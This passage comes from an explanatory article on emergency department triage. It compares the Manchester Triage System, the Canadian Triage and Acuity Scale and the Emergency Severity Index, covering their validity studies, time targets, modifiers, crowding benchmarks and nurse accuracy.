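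*Manchester triage system in paediatric emergency care* (van Veen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2008), a study in Rotterdam and The Hague, found that 54% of children were overtriaged and 12% were undertriaged. Most of these children were only one level away from the reference standard. Disagreement was greatest at level 2, where the nurse's level matched the reference standard for only 119 of 2,897 children. Sensitivity for high urgency was 63%, so the system missed urgent cases as well as overtriaging many other children.

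Nurses also seem to have had doubts about level 2. They overruled the system for 1,714 children, whom the researchers left out of the main analysis. The charts had put 735 of these children in level 2, and the nurses lowered the urgency of nearly all of them. Fever was often the discriminator they overruled. Erasmus MC and Fernando Fonseca had changed their fever rules by the time of the 2017 study, and Zachariasse and colleagues calculated that the changes had improved specificity in children. Because of such local changes, two hospitals that use the Manchester system can put the same child at different levels.

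### Do these standards test what the system is for?

Suppose a man with a sprained ankle and severe pain is placed in level 2, gets pain tablets and goes home. The 2017 study would count him as overtriaged because he didn't need intravenous treatment or a bed, yet the designers intended patients like him to be seen quickly. The Dutch standard for children has a similar problem. It separated the lower three levels by tests, treatment and follow-up, so at those levels it measured resource need more than urgency.

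The Manchester Triage Group had already met this problem. It spent considerable time looking for "sentinel diagnoses", final diagnoses that would show whether the original level had been right, but concluded that even a final diagnosis could not reliably show this. Two people with sprained ankles, for example, can be in very different amounts of pain. The group's audits instead check whether the nurse chose a suitable chart and discriminator. Hospitals in one English region scored between 68% and 95% on this. However, a nurse can follow a chart perfectly and still reach the wrong level if the chart is wrong.

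Zachariasse and colleagues reply that their standard is only a proxy, but that its items are "undoubtedly related to patient urgency" and that several items together work better than any single one. Van Veen and colleagues go further and concede that deaths among children in emergency departments are too rare to use as a test, that harm is hard to trace to a longer wait, and that a child's condition may change between triage and the end of the visit.

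The objection is convincing for much of the overtriage, but less so for the undertriage. The designers' concern for pain explains why a patient might rank higher than the later treatment suggests, but not why, in the 2017 study, 14% to 20% of the adults who went to intensive care or died in the department had started in levels 3 to 5. Some may have got worse after triage, and a few may have been dying patients whom faster treatment could not help, but others were probably ranked too low. *A systematic review on the validity and reliability* (2014), which covered twelve studies of the system, judged its safety low because of undertriage.

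Sepsis, in which an infection damages the body's organs, shows how this can happen. *Manchester Triage System* describes a study of 801 septic patients in Bonn, in which the system had a sensitivity of only about 62% for those whose circulation was failing. The researchers blamed the definition of "shock", which mentions low blood pressure but gives no figure for it. The stopping rule may also contribute because, as in the Australasian scale, several mildly abnormal readings do not add up to a higher level.

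The National Early Warning Score does add such readings together. Zaboli, Sibilio and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the National Early Warning Score and the Manchester Triage System*, tested both on 27,238 patients in Merano, Italy. The score was better at predicting death within 30 days, while the Manchester system was better at predicting admission to hospital and to intensive care. For a random 5% of patients, they also looked at the need for life-saving treatment and at doctors' ratings of priority, and the Manchester system did better on both. A doctor's rating is an opinion, but it is closer to the purpose of triage than death within 30 days is.

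The longest test is *A decade of triage with the Manchester Triage System* (Gräff, Berger and colleagues, 2026), which followed 355,135 patients in Bonn from 2014 to 2023. The researchers measured how well the levels separated patients who went to intensive care from those who did not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They call the yearly results, which ranged from 0.83 to 0.86, stable, but the figure fell from 0.858 in the first year to 0.831 in the last, more than chance would easily explain. They also examined individual deaths among patients in levels 4 and 5. These patients had all been at the end of life, some with terminal HIV, and the researchers judged their low levels correct. Counting every death as a missed emergency would have classified them as undertriaged.

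## The Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale: time targets that are rarely met

The Canadian scale sets a target for how soon a doctor should see patients at each of its five levels. Level 1 patients should be seen immediately, and those at levels 2 to 5 within 15, 30, 60 and 120 minutes. The times match the Australasian ones except at level 2, where the Australasian limit is ten minutes. Canadian departments miss the targets so often that administrators have asked for longer ones. The doctors and nurses who maintain the scale refused, arguing that the times are meant to put patients in the right order.

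### From complaint to level

Beveridge, Clarke and colleagues (1998), in *Implementation Guidelines for The Canadian Emergency Department Triage & Acuity Scale (CTAS)*, started from a group of "sentinel events", defined by patients' eventual diagnoses, and worked back to how people with those conditions usually present. The Manchester Triage Group tried a similar idea and dropped it, but the Canadian designers only needed it to identify which conditions a familiar set of symptoms might conceal.

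Since 2004 nurses have followed a more structured method, which Bullard and colleagues describe in their 2016 revision. The nurse picks a presenting complaint from a national list, which had 165 entries in 2004, and then looks for modifiers, the findings that determine the triage level within that complaint. First-order modifiers apply to many complaints and cover vital signs, pain and how an injury happened. Second-order modifiers apply only to certain complaints, where first-order modifiers could miss something. For example, chest pain that does not seem to come from the heart is still assigned level 2 if it feels "ripping" or "tearing", because the wall of the aorta may have torn. Mental health complaints rely mostly on second-order modifiers, since vital signs and pain rarely show how much danger the patient is in.

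Staff in Manitoba could look up the levels in Shared Health's *Canadian Triage Acuity Scale (CTAS) Interactive Quick Look Booklet* (2023), which predates the latest guidelines but shows how the method works. If several complaints fit a patient, staff choose the one that allows the most urgent level.

For example, a 40-year-old driver whose car has rolled over might walk in unaided with a slightly sore shoulder. His complaint is blunt trauma to several parts of the body, so the nurse first checks the modifiers for that complaint. He has no damage to the nerves or blood vessels of a limb, which would be level 2, and has not spent a long time with his spine immobilised, which would be level 3. He "appears well", which is level 4. The nurse then checks the first-order modifiers. His breathing, circulation and alertness are normal, and mild new shoulder pain is only level 5, but a rollover counts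 as a high-risk mechanism, which is level 2. The most urgent finding determines his level, so a doctor should see him within 15 minutes.

Pain has a grid of its own. The nurse asks for a score out of ten, then works out whether the pain is central (from an organ or body cavity) or peripheral (from skin, soft tissue, bone or a superficial organ) and whether it is new. The booklet gives these levels for adults:

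| Pain score | Central, new | Central, chronic | Peripheral, new | Peripheral, chronic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, 8–10 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate, 4–7 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Mild, 0–3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Central pain ranks higher because it more often has a dangerous cause, and new pain outranks chronic pain for the same reason. The grid therefore treats pain largely as a warning sign. A sprained ankle with severe pain is level 3, with a 30-minute target, whereas the Manchester system puts severe pain of any kind in level 2, with a ten-minute limit. New, moderate abdominal pain is level 3 for adults of any age, so the 70-year-old and the 30-year-old from the Australian example would both have a 30-minute target.

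For children, the booklet bases the level on the pain score alone, with severe pain at level 2, moderate pain at level 3 and mild pain at level 4. This could mislead a nurse assessing a boy with testicular torsion, because the pain can ease for a while if the testicle partly untwists. If his pain was nine out of ten an hour ago and is three at the triage desk, his maximum wait is 60 minutes based on the current score but 15 based on the earlier one. Southern Health, a regional health authority in Manitoba, advises its nurses to use the worst score when they suspect torsion or appendicitis.

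Nurses may overrule the result, but they have more freedom to raise a patient's urgency than to lower it. Beveridge and colleagues encouraged them to raise it on instinct, but told them not to lower it on instinct when the facts suggested a problem. Southern Health has a similar rule for pain scores that do not match how the patient looks: the nurse can lower the urgency by one level at most, but can raise it as far as seems necessary if life or limb may be at risk.

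### Targets that began as ideals

Beveridge and colleagues called the times "ideals" and said they were not standards of care. They justified them on the grounds that some treatments, such as clot-dissolving drugs for a heart attack, work better when started early, and that the times reflected "what most of us would want for family members or ourselves". They also called for more research on how delay affects patients, and warned that detecting important differences might take very large studies. Like the Australasian and Manchester limits, then, the Canadian targets did not come from comparing patients who had waited for different lengths of time.

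Because no department could meet the ideal times for every patient, the guidelines also set the percentage of patients at each level who should be seen within the target time, known in the guidelines as a fractile response. Departments were to see 95% of level 2 patients within 15 minutes and 80% of level 5 patients within two hours. Both percentages are higher than the Australasian College's current thresholds for those levels (80% and 70%), although the Canadian level 2 target allows five more minutes. A department could meet its percentages even if a level 2 patient occasionally waited more than half an hour or a level 5 patient more than six hours.

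They proposed moving level 5 patients up to level 4 if they were still waiting after the two-hour target, so that priority would rise with waiting time. This was meant to stop new arrivals from repeatedly going ahead of them, and to allow for mistakes, since the rules "will not always accurately separate levels III, IV and V". The hospital would keep the original level for its records.

### Why the 2016 revision kept the times

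By 2016 administrators and clinicians were asking the scale's national working group for longer targets, arguing that very few hospitals could meet the existing ones. Bullard and colleagues, writing for the group, kept all five times because the group's predecessors had developed them to ensure that staff prioritised patients appropriately. They conceded that busy departments could not achieve the percentages and proposed replacing those with broader benchmarks.

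That is only part of the history, since Beveridge and colleagues had also wanted departments to measure their performance against the times. The argument is also incomplete, because the numbers 1 to 5 would rank patients equally well with no times attached. The times matter only if someone compares them with how long a patient has waited, and that comparison is hard to use when nearly everyone is overdue. A better reason for keeping the times is that if they were lengthened to fit what hospitals can manage, they would reflect the hospitals' capacity, and staff would learn less from them about what patients need.

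Bullard and colleagues were frank about how loosely the times fit individual patients. They wrote that the levels are meant to be "highly sensitive but not specific". In other words, they should catch nearly everyone who cannot safely wait, even if they also catch many people who can. Many patients at levels 2 and 3, they added, will come to no harm if they wait longer than 15 or 30 minutes. (The sensitivity is a design aim here. They did not report a measurement of it.)

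Suppose 20 people arrive with chest pain that could come from the heart. All of them are assigned to level 2, but perhaps only two have a blocked artery that doctors must reopen at once. Level 2 doesn't distinguish those two from the rest, and the department may not have enough doctors to assess all 20 within 15 minutes. The 2016 revision's solution is to record an electrocardiogram, a quick tracing of the heart's electrical activity, for every such patient and have a doctor look at it within 15 minutes. This is much less work than 20 full assessments and identifies many of the people for whom the target matters most. For stroke, the equivalent is to alert the stroke team or send the patient directly for a scan.

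A missed target is therefore weak evidence that a particular patient came to harm. It is still a reason for concern, because nobody knows which overdue patients have come to harm until someone checks further.

The working group also opposed turning patients away on the basis of their triage level, as some health authorities wanted to do by sending level 4 and 5 patients to community clinics. Bullard and colleagues replied that the scale was meant to rank patients already in the department, not to test whether they should have come. Up to 10% of level 4 patients and 4% of level 5 patients need admission to hospital. They also cited a study in which 6.3% of emergency patients were found, by the time they left, to have had problems that a primary care clinic could have treated. These patients had arrived with the same complaints as those seen in 88% of all visits, so a triage nurse could not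 have identified them from the complaint alone.

### High risk and high acuity

Triage can go wrong if staff follow only the level numbers, as in the case of the driver whose car rolled over. Suppose a woman arrived ten minutes before him with a badly displaced wrist fracture and pain of nine out of ten. Visible deformity and severe new limb pain are both level 3, so the driver outranks her even though he feels almost well.

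Bullard and colleagues call a patient like the driver high-risk but not high-acuity, and they would not let him take the woman's place. They do not define these terms, but the example makes the difference fairly clear. The driver may have an undetected injury, such as slow bleeding in the abdomen, and could deteriorate quickly. The woman needs help for something already happening to her. A delay may not worsen her final result, but straightening the bone will greatly reduce her pain, and she should have painkillers while she waits.

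Staff should put the driver in an inner waiting room or elsewhere within close sight and watch him until a doctor is free. He needs observation more than treatment, and a nurse can observe him while the doctor sees the woman. If he turns pale or his pulse rises, he has become a high-acuity patient and should go first. This is safe only if someone is actually watching him, which is hardest to guarantee when the department is full.

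A doctor who sees only a "2" on a screen cannot tell whether the patient is struggling to breathe or comfortable after a car crash, so the triage nurse has to pass that on another way. In its official description of the scale, the CTAS National Advisory Committee, which represents the national associations of emergency doctors and nurses, says the scale should ensure that "the sickest and highest risk patients" go first when a department is over capacity. Taken literally, that would put the driver back in front of the woman.

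Risk also depends on facts that no examination could reveal. Until 2016, the scale put children up to three years old in level 3 if they looked well but had a fever above 38.5°C. Bullard and colleagues lowered the age limit to 18 months because vaccination had made serious infections in young children less common, so a two-year-old with the same fever and appearance could then wait longer.

### When the waiting room does the harm

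Most modifiers describe what is already wrong with the patient or what might be. The frailty modifier, which the working group added in 2016, also takes account of what a long wait could do. It allows a nurse to move a patient from level 4 or 5 to level 3 if the patient meets any one of these conditions:

- depends completely on others for personal care
- uses a wheelchair all the time
- has a cognitive impairment that limits awareness of surroundings or of time
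- is in the late stages of a terminal illness
- shows signs of wasting and general weakness
- is over 80, unless obviously robust in body and mind

A small cut that does not need stitches is a level 5 problem, and a healthy 30-year-old could wait two hours with it without harm. For an 86-year-old woman with dementia, the wait could do more harm than the cut. Bullard and colleagues point out that a vulnerable patient left in a waiting room may become dehydrated, exhausted and stiff, with untreated pain, and that this can bring on delirium, a state of acute confusion. The modifier shortens her target from two hours to 30 minutes.

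This fits the definition of urgency as the harm caused by delay, and that harm depends partly on the patient's surroundings. A relative who keeps the woman calm and makes sure she drinks would reduce the harm of waiting without changing her medical condition. Similarly, Southern Health passes on a clarification from the National Emergency Nurses Association that "completely dependent" refers to people who have come without anyone to care for them. The modifier also lets the patient with terminal cancer go in level 3, because an hour on a plastic chair may itself seriously harm someone with little time left.

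The second reason for the modifier is that older people's vital signs and symptoms can be misleading. A heart attack, for example, may cause no chest pain. Research cited in *Comparing Older Adults Assigned a Low Acuity Triage Score* suggests that nurses undertriage older adults, who may then deteriorate while they wait. Moving frail patients up gives some protection against such mistakes, but the benefit depends on level 3 patients being seen sooner. If they are waiting five hours, the woman with dementia will spend that time in the same room as before, unless staff also change the conditions in which she waits.

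### What the 2025 guidelines changed

Justin Hall, Joy McCarron and colleagues published new guidelines for the scale in October 2025. Nurses may know them as the 2024 edition. Southern Health began using that edition in May 2025, according to *Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS)*, a page advertising its training course. The Canadian Association of Emergency Physicians (CAEP) considers the guidelines the most substantial modernisation in over a decade. According to CAEP's *CTAS NAC Committee Annual Report (2025-2026)* (2026), every instructor trainer in the country has now learned the new material, and thousands of nurses have started or finished the course.

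The update seems to have kept the scale's basic structure. The course still teaches five levels, and Southern Health tells its nurses that the update added no presenting complaints. Neither Southern Health's guidance nor CAEP's report mentions any change to the time targets or the definitions of the levels, so the 2016 decision to keep the times probably still applies.

The visible changes in Southern Health's guidance are to the modifiers. It gives the normal range for blood sugar as 4 to 14 millimoles per litre, while under Shared Health's 2023 booklet blood sugar did not raise a patient's level until it was below 3 or above 18. Under the guidance, nurses should treat 37.5°C as a fever in frail older people. A newborn up to seven days old can count as frail and go in level 2, which the 2016 definition did not mention. Each change would move some patients to a more urgent level, making the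 scale more sensitive and probably less specific.

New rules can take years to reach the triage desk. The 2023 booklet still applied the fever rule to children up to three years old, seven years after the working group had lowered the age to 18 months. Southern Health's software still lacked several presenting complaints added in 2016. Nurses who wanted to use the latest modifiers before the next software update had to override the computer and record the reason.

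### When everyone is overdue

Paul Atkinson, who heads an emergency department in Saint John, New Brunswick, introduced a debate in 2024 on whether triage is dangerous when hospitals cannot treat urgent patients in time. He and three co-authors, including Ffion Davies, president of the International Federation for Emergency Medicine, object that a triage scale assigns each patient a fixed level based on an ideal maximum wait, then puts everyone in a single queue. They do not want to abolish the scales. In their view, triage systems "fail as soon as target times for further assessment are exceeded", which means they now fail most of the time.

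Suppose that a department can start treating two patients an hour and that two new level 2 patients arrive every hour. If staff always take the most urgent level first, a level 3 patient who arrived at 18:00 will still be waiting at midnight, because people who came in after her keep going ahead. Her level still reflects her condition at 18:00. If ten other level 3 patients are also overdue, the 30-minute target doesn't help staff choose which of the eleven to treat first.

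The levels are still useful when patients wait past their targets, since a level 2 patient should usually still go before a level 4 patient. But staff lose guidance on whom to treat first within each level, and the information behind the level gets older with every hour. FitzGerald and colleagues' argument for having only a handful of levels holds when level 3 means treatment within half an hour, but in a long queue staff have to decide which of eleven level 3 patients comes next. Atkinson and his co-authors note that some clinicians already speak informally of a "2A" and a "2B", but worry that formal subdivisions would make triage more complicated and less consistent.

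They also criticise the Canadian guidelines for prohibiting any change to a level once a nurse has assigned it. Both the guidelines and local practice are more flexible. Beveridge and colleagues described triage as "dynamic" and kept the initially assigned level only for administrative purposes, and Southern Health's nurses can adjust a waiting patient's priority after a reassessment. The danger in practice is that the number everybody sees is still the original one.

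Their first remedy is for staff to reassess every waiting patient regularly, perhaps every hour, and repeat the vital signs. Trained assistants could do much of this. Some hospitals already use a priority score that changes during the visit. A patient with chest pain might start at priority 1, move to a lower priority after a normal electrocardiogram, and return to 1 if a blood test shows heart damage.

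The second is streaming, in which an experienced nurse sends patients to separate queues. People with simple problems go to a clinic or a fast track with its own staff. High-priority patients go directly to a resuscitation area or to a senior doctor who handles time-critical problems, including ones that do not threaten life, such as suspected testicular torsion. Patients whose needs are unclear have a quick test first and are assigned to a queue based on the result.

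Streaming keeps minor cases from waiting indefinitely while sicker patients keep arriving, but it commits some staff to patients who would otherwise be seen last. Atkinson himself asks whether that conflicts with the duty to treat threats to life and limb first. Streaming also requires the nurse to recognise which cases will be quick, and *Time Motion Analysis of Emergency Physician Workload in Urgent Care Settings* found that the Canadian triage level alone was a poor guide to workload for walk-in patients. The debate article is an opinion piece and tests neither remedy, but it cites a systematic review that found enhanced triage to be one of the few effective measures within an emergency department's control.

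### Benchmarks for the whole department

*Emergency department overcrowding*, CAEP's position statement (Li, McLeod and colleagues, June 2026), attributes the delays mainly to access block, in which patients waiting for a ward bed occupy the stretchers and nurses that new arrivals need. Better triage and streaming help, but the statement treats many improvements inside the department as temporary relief.

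They recommend that governments adopt the benchmarks that CAEP first proposed in 2013 as national safety standards:

| Measure | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a doctor first assesses the patient | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Time until transfer to a ward bed | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| Total stay, levels 4 and 5, discharged | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Total stay, levels 1 to 3, discharged | 4 hours | 8 hours |
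| Total stay, all levels, admitted | 8 hours | 12 hours |

The 90th percentile is the time within which nine in ten patients should reach each point. Bullard and colleagues preferred these benchmarks to the old percentages. The benchmarks largely separate the measurement of hospitals from the time limits for individual patients, as Forero and Nugus had suggested for Australia. Assigning a patient a less urgent level does not improve the department's figure for the time to a doctor, because that benchmark is the same for every level.

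For the same reason, the benchmark does not protect the most urgent patients. A department could meet it while level 2 patients waited 50 minutes, if enough other people were seen within the hour. A 90th percentile also doesn't capture the longest waits, since the slowest tenth of patients could wait four hours or fourteen without changing it. Bullard and colleagues expected departments to keep using the levels within this framework, so that level 1 patients would get immediate care and the sicker patients at levels 2 and 3 would follow as soon as possible.

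Hospitals in much of the country miss even these looser standards. In Ontario, the 90th percentile for the time to a doctor was 4.5 hours. New Brunswick did worse. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the province's Auditor General as showing that hospitals met the benchmark for the time from triage to a doctor only 34% of the time, and 44% of the time for level 1. They identify this benchmark as CAEP's, but the separate result for level 1 suggests that the auditors may have used the scale's own times.

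The longest delays come after the doctor's first assessment, when the triage target no longer applies. Li and colleagues report that the 90th-percentile total stay for admitted patients had reached 48.5 hours, up from 33.5 hours in 2021 and four times the benchmark. They also cite evidence that people who arrive at a crowded department tend to have worse outcomes, and die more often, regardless of how long they themselves wait.

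## The Emergency Severity Index: danger first, then the number of resources

The Emergency Severity Index sets no waiting-time targets that a crowded hospital could miss. In version 5, which the Emergency Nurses Association published in 2023, the triage nurse answers up to four questions, called decision points, without having to judge how many minutes the patient can wait.

Some reviews list a maximum waiting time anyway. *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) gives a maximum of ten minutes for level 2 patients and attributes it to the index's handbook. The current handbook has no such limit. It suggests an electrocardiogram within ten minutes for patients with chest pain, but for level 2 patients in general it says only that treatment should begin "rapidly".

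### The four decision points

At decision point A, the nurse asks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing, a blood transfusion, an electric shock to the heart or adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction. If so, the patient is level 1. Tests do not count as lifesaving interventions, even when they are urgent. For example, a patient with signs of a stroke needs a brain scan quickly but is normally level 2 if they are breathing well.

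At decision point B, the nurse asks whether the situation is high-risk. Patients go in level 2 if they are newly confused, in severe pain or distress, or likely to get worse. They also go in level 2 if they are at risk of losing a limb, an organ or their sight, or if their likely condition needs treatment soon. The boy with suspected testicular torsion belongs in this level, as does a hospital worker who has just pricked a finger on a used needle. She feels well and may never fall ill, but she needs to start preventive drugs soon.

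If a patient rates their pain at seven out of ten or more, the nurse should consider level 2 but need not assign it. Severe pain from a kidney stone, cancer or a sickle cell crisis justifies level 2, but a broken wrist usually does not, even at ten out of ten, as long as the nerves and blood vessels are intact. The nurse accepts the patient's rating, treats the pain at the desk with ice, elevation and (where standing orders allow) painkillers, and moves on to the next question. Unlike the Manchester system, the index partly separates pain relief from the patient's place in the queue.

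Only patients whom the nurse has not placed in level 1 or 2 reach decision point C. There the nurse predicts how many types of resource the staff will use before they can decide whether to discharge, admit or transfer the patient. Because the nurse checks for danger first, a level 2 patient who needs a single injection still ranks above a level 3 patient who needs five kinds of test.

At decision point D, the nurse checks the vital signs of everyone still in levels 3 to 5. If an adult has a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92%, the nurse should reconsider the level but does not have to change it. In one of the handbook's examples, a 34-year-old with abdominal pain and vomiting stays at level 3 because her pulse is 102 but her other readings are normal. In another, a 72-year-old with chronic lung disease has an infected cat bite, a pulse of 105 and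 a breathing rate of 24. Her lung disease could explain the readings, but so could sepsis, and her steroids may be masking other signs of infection, so she should go up to level 2.

Version 4 reserved this check for patients who needed at least two types of resource, according to the flow chart in *Emergency Severity Index Conceptual Algorithm, v. 4*, from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the US government agency that published earlier editions of the handbook. Version 5 extends the check to patients who seem to need one type or none. To support checking vital signs, the handbook cites an Iranian study of 551 patients whom nurses had moved from level 3 to level 2. Nearly 98% of them had a fast pulse or fast breathing. This is good evidence for checking level 3 patients, but it doesn't show how many patients at levels 4 and 5 the wider check would catch.

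### Counting resources

The handbook divides what happens in an emergency department into things that count as resources and things that do not:

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Laboratory tests of blood or urine | Tests done at the bedside |
| Electrocardiogram, X-ray | Taking a history, physical examination |
| CT, MRI, ultrasound, angiography | |
| Fluids through a vein | A line into a vein with no fluids running |
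| Medicine by vein, injection into muscle, or nebuliser | Medicine by mouth, tetanus vaccination, repeat prescription |
| Consultation with a specialist | Phone call to the patient's own doctor |
| Stitches or a urinary catheter (one resource) | Dressings, wound checks |
| A procedure under sedation (two resources) | Crutches, splints, slings |

The nurse counts different types, not individual tests. Two blood tests are one resource, and adding a urine test doesn't change that, because all three are laboratory work. A blood test and a chest X-ray are two resources. X-rays of the chest and abdomen are one, but a neck X-ray and a CT scan of the head are two. If the vital signs raise no concern, the level follows from simple arithmetic:

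level = 5 − min(number of resources, 2)

The nurse can stop counting resources at two, so a patient who needs a blood test and an X-ray gets the same level as one who also needs a CT scan, intravenous antibiotics and a surgeon's opinion. The count is therefore a crude measure of the work ahead, and the designers shaped it to sort patients rather than to measure effort. For example, fitting a splint can take a good deal of staff time, but splints don't count. If they did, an ordinary sprained ankle would need two resources, an X-ray and a splint, and would go in level 3 with much more complicated cases.

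Three of the handbook's example patients illustrate the method. The first is a 45-year-old who has had pain and swelling in the lower left leg for two days, since a 12-hour car journey. The patient needs no lifesaving treatment, and the nurse sees no sign of immediate danger. The staff will probably want a blood test and a scan of the leg veins to look for a clot, which count as two resources. The vital signs are normal, so the patient is level 3. If the pulse had been 115, the nurse would have had reason to suspect that part of a clot had reached the lungs, and to consider level 2.

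A healthy 29-year-old woman has pain when she urinates. She needs a urine test, a urine culture, perhaps a pregnancy test, and a prescription. The tests count as one resource because they are all laboratory work, and the prescription does not count. With one resource and normal vital signs, she is level 4.

An otherwise healthy three-year-old with earache needs only an examination and a prescription, neither of which counts as a resource, so the child is assigned level 5. The nurse still checks the vital signs against the child's age, since a pulse of 115 is high for an adult but normal for a small child.

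Local practice can change a patient's level. A 19-year-old with a sore throat is level 4 in a hospital that routinely takes throat cultures and level 5 in one where doctors treat based on the examination. The handbook's general position is that a patient should need the same resources in any emergency department, but a footnote makes an exception for throat cultures.

### Why count resources at all?

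Wuerz and Eitel, who designed the index, thought that predicting resources would make triage more accurate. They believed an experienced nurse could tell at the desk what tests, treatments and consultations a patient was likely to need. Among patients who look stable, the prediction serves as a proxy for acuity, since doctors order tests partly to rule out something serious. Early studies supported this, finding that patients who needed two or more resources had higher rates of hospital admission and death and stayed longer in the department.

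The proxy is useful only if nurses can predict the count. When researchers tested the index in seven American emergency departments, nurses predicted the count correctly about 70% of the time. *Emergency Severity Index*, a 2017 study of an adapted version, reported 64.4% accuracy and low agreement between the resources nurses expected and those the staff used. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because two doctors may order different tests for the same patient.

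The designers also intended the index to help with streaming, which means directing patients to different care areas. AHRQ's *Implementation Handbook and DVDs* lists as one benefit that staff can better identify patients who could safely go to a fast track or an urgent care centre. Resource need matters in its own right here, because a room with no monitors or scanner is suitable for a patient who needs a prescription but not for one who needs a CT scan, whichever of them is more urgent.

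This second reason still holds when the first fails. Suppose a 50-year-old man has felt tired for three months. He is comfortable and his vital signs are normal, but he will need blood tests, a chest X-ray and a CT scan, so he is level 3. A 30-year-old woman beside him has a toothache that she rates at six out of ten. She needs an examination, painkillers by mouth and a dentist in the morning, so she is level 5. Waiting another hour will make almost no difference to him, but she will spend it in pain. If urgency includes the need to relieve suffering, as it does in Forero and Nugus's definition, she is the more urgent patient, yet she ranks two levels lower.

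If a nurse can give her a painkiller at the desk, most of the problem goes away, because she then has little reason to see the doctor before he does. Without the painkiller, the index's ranking is unfair to her. His tests are still worth doing, since three months of tiredness can be the first sign of cancer. Cancer is severe, but he gains nothing from being diagnosed at nine o'clock rather than ten.

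The proxy depends heavily on decision point B. If the nurse wrongly concludes there that a patient is in no danger, the number of tests determines the patient's level when risk should. Many such patients need several tests, which limits the damage by putting them in level 3 instead of level 5, but they then wait among the largest group in the department.

### Why the larger job ranks higher

At decision point C, the index ranks patients higher if they need more resources, because the number of resources is a sign of possible danger, not a measure of the work involved. If one doctor worked through a single queue in order of level, someone who needed five minutes would therefore wait behind several people who needed hours of investigation. This looks inefficient, and it conflicts with the general argument for doing short jobs first.

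A fast track avoids most of the conflict because patients at levels 4 and 5 then wait only behind one another. The level determines which queue a patient joins, and ranking level 3 above level 5 hardly matters. The reasoning behind the index was that patients at levels 4 and 5 could safely wait several hours, but that a fast track would serve them better. Even in a full department, a doctor can sometimes fit in a quick examination of a level 5 patient.

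If the fast track is closed, the levels go back to being a single ranking, and the lack of time limits starts to matter. A patient with a lost inhaler is overdue after two hours under the Australasian scale but never overdue under the index. The Emergency Nurses Association's handbook has no rule, like the one in the original Canadian guidelines, for moving level 5 patients up after a long wait. A nurse should move a patient to a more urgent level only if the patient gets worse before treatment, and never to a less urgent one. Hospitals that want to protect level 5 patients from very long waits have to add their own rule.

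### Taking bed capacity out of the judgement

For version 5, the Emergency Nurses Association removed two questions from decision point B. The handbook's preface does not list them, but it explains the change in terms of beds and waiting, and the new algorithm lacks two version 4 phrases on those subjects. AHRQ's version 4 flow chart summed up decision point B as "shouldn't wait?", and the ESI Triage Research Team's *ESI Triage Algorithm, v. 4* (2004) defined a high-risk patient as one "you would put in your last open bed".

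Nurses had to imagine having exactly one bed left, so a nurse with twelve free beds should have given the same answer as a nurse with none. In practice, according to the preface, nurses in crowded departments tended to choose a level to suit the beds available. A nurse with no free bed may find it hard to say that a patient should have one. And if high-risk patients routinely wait for hours, nurses may start to judge whether someone "shouldn't wait" by the state of the department instead of the patient's condition. The handbook also describes colleagues pressing triage nurses to lower a patient's level because of crowding or short staffing, and calls the practice dangerous.

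The nurse should set the level by the patient's risk, whether or not a bed is available. Lowering the level does not free a bed, and it hides the risk from whoever assigns the next one, who needs that information most when the department is full. It also makes the shortage look smaller, because the records will show fewer high-risk patients waiting than there were. The new handbook says that level 2 patients should not wait, but acknowledges that some will have to.

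The old question forced nurses to be selective by having them imagine a single remaining bed. Selectivity matters because a department that puts too many people in level 2 loses the benefit of having the level. Version 5 relies instead on descriptions of high-risk patients, with a long list of examples. It is still unclear whether the change has made nurses more accurate, because the large American studies of the index all use data from before 2023.

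### How often nurses choose the right level

The handbook reports that nurses choose the correct level 59% of the time and that their accuracy at decision point B is about 43%. The two figures come from different kinds of study.

Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, gave 69 nurses in four Swiss hospitals a written test of 30 practice cases from an earlier handbook, translated into German. The nurses agreed with the handbook's answers 59.6% of the time. They did worst on the most urgent cases, with 43% correct at level 1 and 48% at level 2, compared with 73% at level 3. More experienced nurses scored no better than the rest. Most nurses (78%) felt confident in their answers.

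The handbook's other source for the 59% is a 2018 study led by Mistry, though the reference list gives a different 2018 paper by Mistry, on nurses' opinions of the index. According to the summary in JournalFeed's *ESI*, 87 nurses in Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the United States assessed 25 standard cases. They chose the right level for 59% of all cases and 44% of the high-acuity cases.

A written case gives the nurse a few lines of text and no patient to look at. Jordi and colleagues doubted that their own test measured skill well. They judged two of the level 1 cases ambiguous, including one that only a single nurse got right, and found that a translation error in a third case had changed abnormal stool to normal stool. The nurses agreed well with one another, scoring 0.78 on a measure similar to kappa. This could be because their training had left them with the same misconceptions,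 or because the cases led them to the same reasonable answers, which differed from the handbook's. Jordi and colleagues cite studies in which an expert checked real triage decisions afterwards and found accuracy between 77% and 94%.

The figure for decision point B does come from real patients. Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning*, drew a random sample of 800 triage records from two American hospitals. Three clinicians assigned levels without seeing the nurses' choices, and settled disagreements by discussion and by consulting the handbook. They dropped 71 records because the information was too incomplete or they could not agree on a level. The nurses had chosen the right level in 59.8% of the remaining 729.

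The clinicians judged that 145 of these patients belonged in level 2. The nurses had put 60 of them (41.4%) there and 84 in a less urgent level. The nurses had often missed warning signs in the record, and chose the right level for only 37% of 35 patients with a markedly fast pulse. The clinicians' stricter view seems to have had some basis, since they put 62% of the patients who were later admitted to hospital in level 1 or 2, while the nurses had put 36% there.

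There are reasons to be cautious about this result. A nurse at the desk sees things that are never recorded. The clinicians, working individually and without a waiting room to manage, matched the final answer only about 75% of the time, even though their own votes had helped decide it. Mednition paid for the study, which also tested the company's triage software. The software chose the right level for 75.9% of the patients, about as often as the clinicians did. Two of the researchers, one of them a Mednition employee, later contributed to the handbook that cites the result.

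### What 5.3 million visits showed

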